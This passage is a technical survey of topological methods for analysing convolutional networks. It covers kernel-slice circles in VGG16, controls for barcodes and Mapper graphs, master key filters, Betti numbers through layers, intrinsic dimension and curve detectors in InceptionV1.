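One way to check whether a circle is real is to vary p, the fraction of slices kept. If most slices lie close to a thin circle, the empty centre stays about the same size as p increases, whereas in the noise it steadily shrinks. The VGG16 graphs use only one value of p for each layer. In layer 13, p = 0.3 removed about 183,500 of the 262,144 slices, so the graph contains no information about them.

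The choice of lenses also needs checking. When edges dominate a layer, a ring of edges is easiest to see in the plane of the first two principal components, while bullseyes and other patterns outside that plane land near the middle. Redrawing the graph with the third and fourth components would show whether those patterns have a shape of their own. A barcode doesn't need lenses, because it is computed from the distances between slices in all nine coordinates.

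### The same k in layers of different sizes

With k = 100, the density filter compares each slice with the nearest 2.4% of slices in layer 2 but only the nearest 0.04% in layer 13. If the slices were spread evenly over the sphere, the hundredth neighbour would be about 48 degrees away in layer 2 and about 25 degrees away in layer 13. This alone could cause a difference between the two layers' graphs.

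In layer 13, a group of 101 nearly identical slices is enough to count as dense. Each filter there has 512 slices, so a dense spot in the graph might come from a single filter. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) measured how much of the variance among each filter's slices one principal component explains in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. It found that a filter's slices are often roughly scaled copies of one pattern, or "blueprint". Standardising removes the scale and leaves one tight clump, or two opposite clumps if some copies are negative.

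Using k = 6,400 in layer 13 would match the 2.4% of layer 2 and prevent one filter from supplying all the neighbours. A cleaner solution is to count only neighbours from other filters, and to draw equal-sized samples from all layers so that the same k works for every layer.

### Weak slices at full strength

Standardising scales every slice to length 1, however small its weights were. The study of photograph patches first discarded the 80% of patches with the lowest contrast. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson mention no such step for kernel slices, although Gavrikov and Keuper found that nearly inactive slices are common in trained networks.

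The cut should use a slice's length after its average is subtracted. The slice with columns 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 has length 3.01, more than K's 2.45, so a cut on the raw weights would keep it. Subtracting the average reduces its length to 0.245, a tenth of K's.

A single cut-off on slice length for the whole network would work poorly. Gavrikov and Keuper report that the range of weights within a slice generally shrinks with depth, so a fixed cut-off would remove more slices from deeper layers, whether or not they matter less. Lengths within a layer are not fully comparable either, because the scale of each input channel is partly arbitrary. We can correct for this by multiplying each slice's length by the typical size of its channel's activations and then ranking the slices within each filter. Colouring the Mapper graph by this corrected length would show whether weak slices make up the ring.

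### Choosing random controls

The simplest control is an untrained copy of the network. Its initial weights are normally independent random numbers with equal variances, so the standardised slices cover the sphere evenly. In the plane of K and K′ they fill a disc that is densest in the middle, rather than forming a ring. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson come closest to this control with their graphs of small networks early in training, before the circle forms. For VGG16 they show only the fully trained network.

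Beating an untrained network is a low bar, because almost any regularity in the weights would do it. A harder control is to shuffle the nine weights *within* each slice, which preserves the slice's average and length but destroys its pattern. The weights of K, for example, have 1,680 possible arrangements, and only eight of them are straight edges. (Shuffling whole slices among filters is useless here, because it leaves the cloud of points unchanged.)

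The hardest control is noise drawn with the layer's own average and covariance, as in the first example. Because this noise has the same variance in every direction as the layer, it reproduces the strength of the edge patterns. If the real loop is no longer than the loops from this noise, edges may still be common, but the slices provide no further evidence for a circle.

No control based on barcodes can show that the patterns along a loop are edges. Applying the same rearrangement of the nine positions to every slice leaves all the distances between slices unchanged, so the barcode stays the same even though the patterns no longer look like edges. Identifying edges requires inspecting the slices themselves or measuring how well they match K(θ). Measuring the match is easy and needs neither k nor p. Among evenly spread random slices, about 0.7% have a correlation above 0.9 with an edge at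 some angle. Calculating the same percentage for a trained layer would show directly whether edges are unusually common there.

### A protocol for one layer

The following order keeps the number of choices manageable. The specific values are reasonable starting points, and nobody has tested them on VGG16.

1. Draw 64 filters and 64 input channels at random, which gives 4,096 slices. In layer 2 of VGG16 this is the whole layer, while in deeper layers it is a sample of the same size.
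2. Subtract each slice's average, compute the corrected length, and discard the weakest half of each filter's slices. Then standardise the remaining slices, about 2,048 in all. Repeat with the weakest quarter removed to see whether the cut-off matters.
3. Set k to 1% of the remaining slices, or about 20, and count only neighbours from other filters. Try 0.5% and 2.5% as well.
4. Use p = 0.3 for the main result, and decide this before looking at any graph. Then repeat with p = 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and report where the loop disappears.
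5. Compute the barcode and record the birth, death and length of its longest loop. Even p = 0.9 leaves only about 1,843 points, fewer than the 1,920 from the digit networks for which Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson computed one.
6. Put 99 sets of each kind of control through the same steps. If none has a longer loop than the real slices, the chance of such a result from the control alone is about 1%. Over 12 layers, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%.
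7. Draw new samples of filters and channels, and report how often the loop returns. For layer 2, and preferably for every layer, repeat the analysis on a second training run.
8. Draw the Mapper graph last, to see which patterns lie along the loop. Print individual slices beside the nodes as well as averages.

Step 7 draws whole filters and channels because the slices within a filter are not independent. It draws them without replacement because the usual bootstrap draws some items twice, and two identical slices are at distance zero, which would make them look dense.

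Failing to find a loop would be weaker evidence than finding one that passes every step. One small network has 2,048 second-layer slices, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson needed more than one such network to get a clear barcode, so samples of this size may be too small to reveal a faint circle. Deeper layers have enough slices for larger samples.

### Topological measures of generalisation

Some research instead uses barcodes of weights to predict how well a network handles data it was not trained on. Because a network's weights have too many dimensions to study directly, *Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis* (2023) treats its convolutional kernels as a space with their own topology. The paper uses persistent homology to define a measure called Convolutional Topology Representation, intended to determine how well the network generalises to its test set. It also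 analyses how different training methods affect the topology of convolutional layers.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had reported a related pattern in first layers, where the length of the longest loop was connected to test accuracy during training. Such a connection can be useful, but it is not necessarily evidence for a particular shape, because test accuracy and the strength of edge patterns may both increase during training, and the noise example shows that stronger edge patterns are enough to lengthen a loop's bar.

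*Addressing Caveats of Neural Persistence with Deep Graph Persistence* found that neural persistence, the older measure based on connections instead of slices, depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on how concentrated the large ones are. In the later layers of deep networks, there was no relevant spatial structure, and neural persistence was roughly equivalent to the variance. This result does not carry over directly to Convolutional Topology Representation, which is a different measure, but it is a good reason to compare any topological measure with simple statistics.

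### What Gavrikov and Keuper's database adds

Large surveys of kernels provide evidence without relying on density filters or barcodes. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the entropy of each layer with that of random slices. For each sample size, ranging from 2 to about two million, they drew 1,000 sets of random 3 x 3 slices and recorded the lowest entropy. For layers as large as those after the first in VGG16, the curve they fitted gives a threshold of about 0.95, almost the maximum, which occurs when all nine patterns are equally strong. A layer of only edges, spread evenly over all angles, would have an entropy of about 0.30.

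Trained layers score 0.69 on average, so most are clearly not random, but they vary in more ways than a pure circle of edges would. The noise in the first example scores 0.80 over its eight directions. Variances that uneven are therefore ordinary in trained networks, although the strongest patterns need not be edges.

Entropy falls with depth by different amounts in different kinds of network. In large networks trained on small images, which had far more capacity than they needed, the entropy of some deep layers was close to zero. These layers contained almost only scaled copies of one pattern, which rules out an evenly filled circle. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs had higher entropy throughout and almost no near-zero slices in their deeper layers. Any claim that edges persist with depth should therefore specify which networks it covers.

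Slices in the database change only modestly with depth and rarely look random, which supports the VGG16 result. The database cannot confirm that the slices form a circle, because the entropy depends only on variances and the histograms treat one component at a time.

### Recurring patterns in depthwise kernels

Many newer networks use depthwise convolution, in which each input channel has just one slice, and a separate 1 x 1 layer mixes the channels. This separates the spatial pattern from the mixing, which makes the slices easier to study. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million 5 x 5 depthwise kernels and as many 7 x 7 ones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to represent each kernel by a single number between 0 and 1. They divided this range into clusters by looking at the rebuilt patterns.

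The main patterns were bright spots with dark surrounds, dark spots with bright surrounds, crosses, and edges. In the networks with 7 x 7 kernels, the method classified 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2 tiny, 81% in HorNet tiny and 57% in ConvMixer. Chance cannot explain these percentages, because the correlation between a random 7 x 7 pattern and a given one is typically about 0.14, and the method required at least 0.7.

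For 3 x 3 kernels the typical chance correlation is 0.35, so clusters are harder to tell apart. The autoencoder did not fit these kernels well, and Babaiee and colleagues instead used k-means, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups. With ten groups, it gave similar spots and edges in MobileNetV3. This is weaker evidence, since k-means returns ten groups whether or not the data are actually clustered.

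The patterns occur at every depth, but their proportions change. In ConvNeXtV2 tiny, spots dominate the early layers. Crosses become more common with depth while spots and edges become rarer, and in the last convolutional layer nearly all the classified kernels are crosses. In EfficientNet-B4, crosses are much less common. Edges persist in these networks, but they do not dominate nearly every layer as they do in the VGG16 graphs. Crosses appear here in individual kernels, which suggests that the crossings in VGG16 could be real patterns and not just averages of lines.

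The method could not have distinguished clusters of vertical and horizontal edges from a circle of edges at every angle. An edge at 45 degrees has a correlation of 0.71 with both the vertical and the horizontal edge, just above the required 0.7, so edges at every angle would count as vertical or horizontal. The edge clusters therefore don't rule out a circle, even though they contain vertical and horizontal edges and so seem more like the clusters in the grey CIFAR-10 networks.

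Babaiee and colleagues also printed random slices from ordinary convolutional layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks and saw no discernible structure. This observation and the rings in VGG16 can both be correct. In the noise example, the densest 30% of slices form a clear ring, but only 11% of all slices have a correlation above 0.9 with an edge, so a few slices picked at random from such a layer would look jumbled.

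### Eight patterns in place of thousands

A follow-up asked how many of these patterns a network needs. Babaiee and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, took 50 patterns from an autoencoder and replaced each trained 7 x 7 kernel with its closest match, allowing any scaling and any added constant. They then removed patterns one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. After a second search around the ten best patterns, they settled on eight. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet without any retraining:

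| Kernels | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly sampled patterns | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly sampled patterns | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 selected patterns | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random patterns | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

ConvNeXtV2 Huge has 49,632 depthwise kernels, so a loss of 3.5 percentage points is small. The search used only ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, but the eight patterns it found also worked in HorNet, which has a different design. The random control is less informative than it looks, because ten patterns from the autoencoder did almost as badly in the ConvNeXtV2 networks. Apparently, losing even a few important patterns ruins these networks, so a score near zero does not show that the replacements had nothing in common with the trained kernels.

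Two of the eight patterns are smooth edges, one vertical and one horizontal, and none is a diagonal edge. Another is hardly an edge. Its weight one step below the centre is 0.94 and no other weight exceeds 0.23 in magnitude, so it mostly shifts its input by one pixel. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) found that standard smoothing and edge formulas describe the learned kernels well, and that replacing the kernels with these idealised versions reduces accuracy only slightly. Edges are therefore still useful in deep layers, but the networks don't need a full circle of edge orientations.

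Babaiee and colleagues also trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny from scratch with the eight patterns frozen and only an added constant trainable in each kernel. It reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for normal training. They don't report a matching run with eight random frozen patterns, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy depends on the patterns and how much the trainable 1 x 1 layers could achieve with almost any fixed kernels.

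*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct test of whether a kernel's depth matters. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny network on ImageNet's man-made objects, froze its depthwise kernels, and retrained the rest on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without the transfer. Randomly shuffling the kernels across layers lowered it only to 86.2%. Using only kernels from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9% again.

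So kernels from different depths are nearly interchangeable in this network, and edges could persist with depth simply because the spatial filtering changes little. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, kept 92.5% of its accuracy in the same kind of transfer, but its frozen filters also included most of the mixing between channels. Deep layers seem to differ from shallow ones mainly in this mixing, which a cloud of separate kernel slices leaves out.

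## How the shape of activations changes with depth

Unlike separate kernel slices, a layer's activations reflect the mixing between channels. Most topological studies of activations examine classes. For example, a researcher feeds in many images of dogs, represents each image's activations in a layer as points, and measures the shape that the points from all the images form. A large study from 2020 found that these shapes become simpler with depth. Later measurements complicate that finding by showing that the points can also spread into more dimensions before they contract. The result also depends on how the researcher turns a layer's output into points.

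### From a layer's output to a point cloud

For one image, a convolutional layer outputs c channels, each an n x m grid. The table lists the main ways to turn this block of numbers into points. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the last four in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*.

| What one point is | Points per image | Coordinates per point |
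|---|---|---|
| the whole block | 1 | c × n × m |
| the average over all positions | 1 | c |
| one random position | 1 | c |
| the position with the longest activation vector | 1 | c |
| a position that mostly covers the object, or mostly the background | 1 or 5 | c |
| every position separately | n × m | c |

Suppose a set of images differs only in the position of a wheel, which moves once around the edge of an otherwise plain picture. Each position activates a different part of the block, so the whole-block points form a loop. The averages over positions are all nearly the same, as are the vectors at the strongest position, so in those clouds the loop shrinks almost to a single point. The same layer and images can therefore give b1 = 1 or b1 = 0, depending on how each image is turned into a point. Both values are correct, because averaging keeps information about what is in the image but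 discards where it is.

### Betti numbers through the layers

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, started with artificial data whose Betti numbers they knew. In one data set, each of the two classes consisted of nine solid rings, each linked with a ring from the other class, as in a chain. Both classes therefore started with b0 = 9 and b1 = 9. Naitzat and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer below, until they made no errors on the training points and almost none (about 0.01%) on new ones. They repeated this at least 30 times for each network design.

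Each class nearly always ended up as a single component without loops or cavities. Networks with ReLU needed the fewest layers for this. Networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, needed more, and networks with tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to between −1 and 1, needed the most. The loops of the linked rings lasted longer than any other feature, especially with tanh. In networks with fewer layers, most of the simplification happened in the final layers.

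To compare layers of different widths, they linked each point to its 14 or 35 nearest neighbours, depending on the data, and measured distance by counting links. They chose values that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input, then used them in every layer. They could check these values only on the input, though, and a layer that stretches some regions and squeezes others might need different ones.

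To test on real images, they reduced each MNIST image to 50 principal components and trained ten-layer networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits. The table gives b0 + b1 + b2 for the zeros. Two points count as joined if the number of links between them is no more than the scale.

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
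| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 525 to 1 depends on the scale. At scale 3.5, the zeros already form one simple piece at the input, so there is nothing left to simplify. Naitzat and colleagues used a third of the test images for this computation, which should include roughly 330 zeros, so the starting count is larger than the number of points. Many of the 525 features are probably gaps in a sparse sample and not properties of handwritten zeros. The table is good evidence that the points of a class draw together with depth, but weaker evidence that the network removes real holes from the class.

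### How ReLU removes a loop

A continuous map with a continuous inverse, called a homeomorphism, cannot change Betti numbers. Applying tanh to every coordinate is such a map, but applying ReLU is not, because it sends all negative numbers to zero. Take a circle of radius 1 and a layer with two neurons that subtracts a threshold t from each coordinate and then applies ReLU:

$$(x,y)\mapsto\big(\max(x-t,0),\ \max(y-t,0)\big).$$

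With t = 0, the upper right quarter of the circle stays in place. The upper left quarter collapses onto the vertical axis, the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis, and the lower left quarter onto the origin. The result is the outline of a quarter disc, which is still a loop.

With t = 0.75, no point on the circle has both coordinates above the threshold, because they can't both exceed 0.707. Every point therefore lands on one of the axes, and the circle becomes an L with arms of length 0.25 and no loop. So a ReLU layer can remove a loop, but whether it does depends on its weights and thresholds. With tanh instead of ReLU, the circle would remain a loop for every t.

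In practice, networks with tanh reduced the Betti numbers too. Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to rounding, since a computer stores the tanh of a large number as exactly 1. The weights can also be responsible, because a layer is not a homeomorphism if its weight matrix has no inverse, whatever activation function follows (Shahidullah, 2022, *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*). Leaky ReLU is a homeomorphism but still simplified the data faster than tanh, so invertibility does not fully explain the ranking of the three functions.

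### Separating two classes

A classifier usually ends with a flat boundary, so the earlier layers have to make the classes separable by one. Naitzat and colleagues illustrate this with two concentric circles, one for each class, which no straight line can separate. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds each circle onto its arc in the first quadrant. A ReLU network can do this because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). If the circles have radius 1 and 2, then x + y is at most √2 ≈ 1.41 on the inner arc and at least 2 on the outer one, so the line x + y = 1.7 separates them.

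A network could also separate the classes without removing the loops, by adding a third coordinate close to x² + y². This would put the circles at heights of about 1 and 4, and a flat plane between them would separate the classes. Falling Betti numbers therefore don't directly measure how separable the classes are.

Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky measured separability more directly in 2020. They treated the activations from all images of one class as a manifold and asked how many such manifolds, per dimension of the layer, a flat boundary can typically divide into two arbitrary groups. The limit is about two per dimension for single points, or 1,024 points in a 512-dimensional layer, and lower for manifolds that are more spread out or have more dimensions. They found that the limit rises with depth in trained convolutional networks as the class manifolds become smaller and lower-dimensional.

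### Dimension rises before it falls

Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the two nearest neighbours of each point. Let μ be the distance to the second nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional shape, then

$$\text{fraction of points with a ratio above }\mu=\mu^{-d}.$$

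Half of the points therefore have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a surface and 1.02 for a 32-dimensional shape.

They fed 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a ResNet with 104 layers. Each image gave one point per layer, made from the whole output.

| Place in the network | Coordinates | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 32.4 |
| First ReLU | 16,384 | 51.2 |
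| End of first group of blocks | 65,536 | 93.5 |
| End of second group | 32,768 | 67.0 |
| End of third group | 16,384 | 44.9 |
| Average over positions | 256 | 16.2 |
| Ten class scores | 10 | 8.1 |
| Ten class probabilities | 10 | 2.8 |

The estimated dimension nearly triples before it falls. Ansuini and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in image networks in 2019. The dimension also rose between some layers of VGG16 in a study that Gafvert and colleagues build on. The later fall is consistent with classes drawing together, but the drop from 44.9 to 16.2 occurs when the network averages each channel over all its positions, which discards information about location, as in the wheel example.

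A layer of this kind cannot raise the dimension of a smooth shape, because it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The estimated dimension can still rise, because the estimate describes the shape only at the scale of the gaps between sampled points. Gafvert and colleagues suggest that the layers fold the manifold repeatedly until it fills more dimensions, like a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball. Images that were far apart can then become close neighbours. The researchers suggest that this folding may be linked to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image causes a wrong answer. The connection isn't obvious, because folding brings different images together, whereas an attack moves nearly identical images apart.

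Uneven stretching could raise the estimated dimension without folding. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip of length 10 and width 0.001. Neighbours are typically about 0.01 apart, ten times the width, so the strip looks one-dimensional. If a layer multiplies the width by 10,000, the same points fill a square and look two-dimensional. Early layers may do something similar by amplifying fine textures that hardly affect the distances between raw images.

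Gafvert and colleagues also computed barcodes and measured each loop by log(death/birth), which is close to 0 for a loop that fills in soon after it appears. The sum of this measure over all loops fell in the first two steps, where the dimension rose. They had expected folding to cause this fall, but it isn't independent evidence of folding, because distances in high-dimensional point clouds tend to be nearly equal, which by itself brings births and deaths closer together.

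Random samples of 80% of the images gave similar dimensions. This makes large random errors unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects every sample, and 10,000 points are very few for a 90-dimensional shape. The rise and fall in dimension is probably more reliable than a specific estimate such as 93.5.

### Comparing the layers of ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues studied ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, also trained on CIFAR-10. For every convolutional layer, they took the strongest position from each of 1,000 test images and computed persistent homology. They compared the layers' barcodes using the sliced Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance, they treated each bar as a point with birth and death as its coordinates, projected the points onto lines at many angles, and measured how far one set must move to match the other.

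The distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern that earlier researchers had found with other measures and attributed to the network's shortcuts. The pattern was almost the same across 100 networks trained from different random starts, with an average correlation of about 0.91. This is encouraging for topological methods because it means a layer's barcode reflects more than the random start of one training run.

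The measure was less successful in a second test, which removed principal components from a layer's activations to see when the distance would detect the removal. That point depended heavily on the layer's depth, and Purvine and colleagues conclude that the measure fails the test. A distance between barcodes also doesn't identify what differs. Doubling all of a layer's activations doubles the length of every bar, so unless one rescales the layers first, part of the distance may reflect the size of the activations instead of their arrangement.

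Their Mapper graphs are easier to interpret. They built the graphs from all 50,000 training images, using the length of the activation vector as the lens. In layer 16, the graph has a central region of short vectors in which the classes are mixed. Branches of longer vectors extend from it, and each branch contains mostly one class. The branches are much less distinct in earlier layers, but they already appear in layer 15 when the activations are sampled from positions that mostly cover the object. Last-layer graphs for ten ImageNet classes have similar branches in ResNet-18, two Inception networks and AlexNet.

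Background positions also separate the classes in layers 15 and 16. Purvine and colleagues take this as a sign that background pixels matter for classification. But at that depth the full receptive field is wider than the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image, so a "background" position may still respond to the object.

They also measured how well each graph separates the classes. A node's purity is 1 divided by the number of classes in it, and average purity rises with depth. This measure is rather crude, since a node with 99 deer and one cat has purity 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. A node with a single image always has purity 1, so average purity could rise simply because the nodes get smaller. Shuffling the class labels and measuring again would show how much of the rise comes from node size.

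### Why loops fade in noisy layers

Shahidullah tried to follow a torus with a Klein bottle-like twist through a small fully connected network. At the input, the shape's barcode had two long bars for loops. The network learned to distinguish points on the shape from random noise with about 98% accuracy. Similar loops appeared in the first two layers, but with much shorter bars. In the third layer of the ReLU version, the clusters were too noisy to compute a barcode. The loops seemed to last longer with tanh. Shahidullah calls the experiment preliminary, and it can't show whether the network destroyed the loops or noise hid them.

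Even small amounts of noise can hide a loop when there are many coordinates. Place the eight edges from earlier on a circle of radius 1 inside a 512-dimensional space, and add independent noise to every coordinate with standard deviation σ. The noise adds about 2 × 512 × σ² to the *squared* distance between any two points:

| σ | Birth of the loop | Death of the loop | Death divided by birth |
|---|---|---|---|
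| 0 | 0.77 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.77 | 2.44 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 6.45 | 6.66 | 1.03 |

With σ = 0.2, random differences between pairs are about as large as the bar, so the loop would be very hard to detect. More points would not help, because the noise separates even points that belong at the same place on the circle. Averaging repeated measurements or projecting onto the right few dimensions would help, but choosing those dimensions requires knowing where the circle is. A barcode without a loop is therefore weak evidence that a deep layer has none.

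### Larger networks, simpler measurements

In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues considered it largely infeasible to analyze data sets like CIFAR-10 and ImageNet directly with the technology available. Faster software has since made larger networks practical to study, but recent studies also simplify the problem by using small samples of images and relying mainly on connected components, which take much less computation than loops or cavities.

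Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether unfamiliar images simplify as much as familiar ones. They trained one ResNet18 on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. For unfamiliar images, they used the related collections EMNIST and CIFAR-100. They drew 150 images at a time, computed the barcode of the 512-dimensional layer before the classifier, and repeated this 50,000 times. The table gives 95% intervals for the average length of the bars for components:

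| Network trained on | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 to 1.12 | 1.00 to 1.11 | 1.30 to 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 to 1.59 | 1.53 to 1.72 | 2.27 to 2.46 |

Based on the midpoints of the intervals, the bars for unfamiliar images were about 31% longer than those for test images in the first network and 46% longer in the second. The bars for loops were short everywhere, and their ranges overlapped.

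These averages mostly measure how closely the images are packed. If 150 images form ten tight clusters, 140 of the 149 bars that end do so within a cluster. Longer bars therefore mean that unfamiliar images are more spread out, which is a useful warning sign but gives little information about the shape they form. The intervals describe variation between batches of images from the same network, and a second training run could give different values. The method also needs a batch of images, so it cannot directly flag a single one.

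*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) presents an interactive tool that tracks components through a network's layers. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that for components alone, persistent homology gives essentially the same result as single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly joins the closest groups. Their main example is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, but they also applied the tool to ResNet-50.

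The experiment used 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, and two scores. Purity here is the fraction of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster, and homogeneity is the fraction that belong to their class's largest cluster. Purity stayed above 0.95 in every layer of the transformer. Homogeneity was about 0.05 in the early and middle layers, then jumped to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. Homogeneity is 0.05 when every image is its own cluster, because each class's largest cluster then contains only one of its 20 images. Purity alone can be misleading, because it would be 1 in that case.

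The way HOLE chooses a scale may exaggerate the jump. It uses the class labels to find the scale with the highest value of

$$Q=0.7\times\text{purity}+0.3\times\text{homogeneity}.$$

With every image in its own cluster, Q = 0.715. A grouping with purity 0.8 and homogeneity 0.5 has a slightly lower Q of 0.71, so HOLE would choose the single-image clusters instead and report a homogeneity of 0.05. Images could therefore start to group by class several layers before the reported homogeneity rises.

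The tool seems more useful for comparing versions of one network. When Athreya and Rosen compressed the transformer by storing its weights with less precision, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. This suggests that compression disturbed the grouping of classes more than you would guess from accuracy alone.

### Why edges can persist while classes simplify

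Falling Betti numbers are compatible with the edge patterns in VGG16's later layers because the two results describe different kinds of points. Each point is a kernel slice in the VGG16 result and an input in the work of Naitzat and colleagues, where a falling b1 means that the inputs of one class no longer form a loop.

In fact, a circle of slices can help a network remove a loop of images. Suppose one class consists of images of a single edge at any angle θ, and a layer has eight edge slices at angles φ of 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. With the right scaling, each slice gives the output

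$$\max(\cos(\theta-\varphi),0).$$

The eight outputs change steadily with θ and return to their starting values after a full turn, so the images form a loop in this layer. If a neuron in the next layer adds up the eight outputs, the total stays between 2.41 and 2.61 at every angle, so the loop collapses to a short interval with b1 = 0. The slices still form a circle, and their even spacing makes the total nearly independent of the angle. With only the slices at 0 and 45 degrees, the total would range from 0 to 1.85, and the neuron would miss many of the edges.

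A layer can also keep a feature smoothly ordered while the topology of the classes becomes simpler. The curve manifold that Fel and colleagues report in InceptionV1 describes variation in one feature, which images from many classes can share. The Betti numbers of a class's activation cloud cannot confirm or rule out such a curve, because the cloud also includes all the other features of those images.

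## Using sparsity to recover families of features from activations

A cloud of activations mixes many features, but a single position in an image usually contains only a few of the features that the layer can represent. Sparse methods use this to split each activation vector into a few contributions, whose shapes researchers can then study separately. Density filtration plays a similar role for weights by removing the points that surround a simple shape.

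The best test case is a family of features in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Researchers have described this family as ten neurons, as a larger set of learned directions and, most recently, as a single closed loop.

### Ten neurons for curves

Curve neurons appear in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues focus on ten of them in the third of these layers, mixed3b. A neuron here is one channel observed at one position. Each of the ten responds most to curves at one orientation, and responds less as the curve rotates away from it.

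This is hard to test on photographs because clear curves are rare in them and nobody has labelled their orientations. One of the ten neurons was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Curves, including imperfect ones, accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Many of the other images that activated it contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

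The team therefore drew curves of known radius and orientation and recorded each neuron's tuning curve, a graph of its response against one property of the drawing. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes this as a standard method in neuroscience. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average. The team also drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line ran along its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. Rounding off the corner raised the response further, so the neurons don't simply respond to any edge at the right angle. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift their responses by several standard deviations.

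*Curve Circuits* (2021), from the same project, builds artificial curve neurons by hand, using ideas learned from InceptionV1's weights. The artificial neurons respond to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones do across a range of radii and orientations.

The ten neurons' preferred orientations go all the way round the circle, but with two large gaps and some smaller ones. The gaps exist partly because mixed3b also has "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to curves at two very different orientations.

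### Rotated copies

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) treats the ten neurons as rotated copies of one feature. If the neurons' preferred orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees would shift each neuron's response to the next neuron. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance.

The weights between layers have a matching order. Each curve neuron has positive weights from earlier curve neurons with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the neuron's orientation. Unlike a circle of kernel slices, this order depends on which input channel each slice applies to, so it orders whole filters. The published example may be tidier than the rest of the family, because Olah and colleagues chose its four neurons, spaced 90 degrees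 apart, partly for their clean weights.

Other families repeat sooner. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, have two angles, the hue h and the orientation θ. Changing h by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, just as half a turn does:

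$$(h+180^\circ,\ \theta)=(h,\ \theta+180^\circ).$$

Adding 180 degrees to both angles therefore leaves the detector unchanged. For the edges and lines on the Klein bottle, half a turn also reversed the second angle. Here neither angle reverses, so a complete family of colour-contrast detectors would fill a torus.

### Learned directions in the gaps

A sparse autoencoder can look for curve features that no single neuron carries. Here x is again an activation, and each z is the coefficient of a learned direction d. In the definition that Bhalla and colleagues give, training minimises

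$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. W is a learned matrix that computes the coefficients, and ReLU keeps them from being negative. R(z) penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Common choices for R are the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 penalty, and a fixed limit on how many coefficients can be active. The directions have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the L1 penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients.

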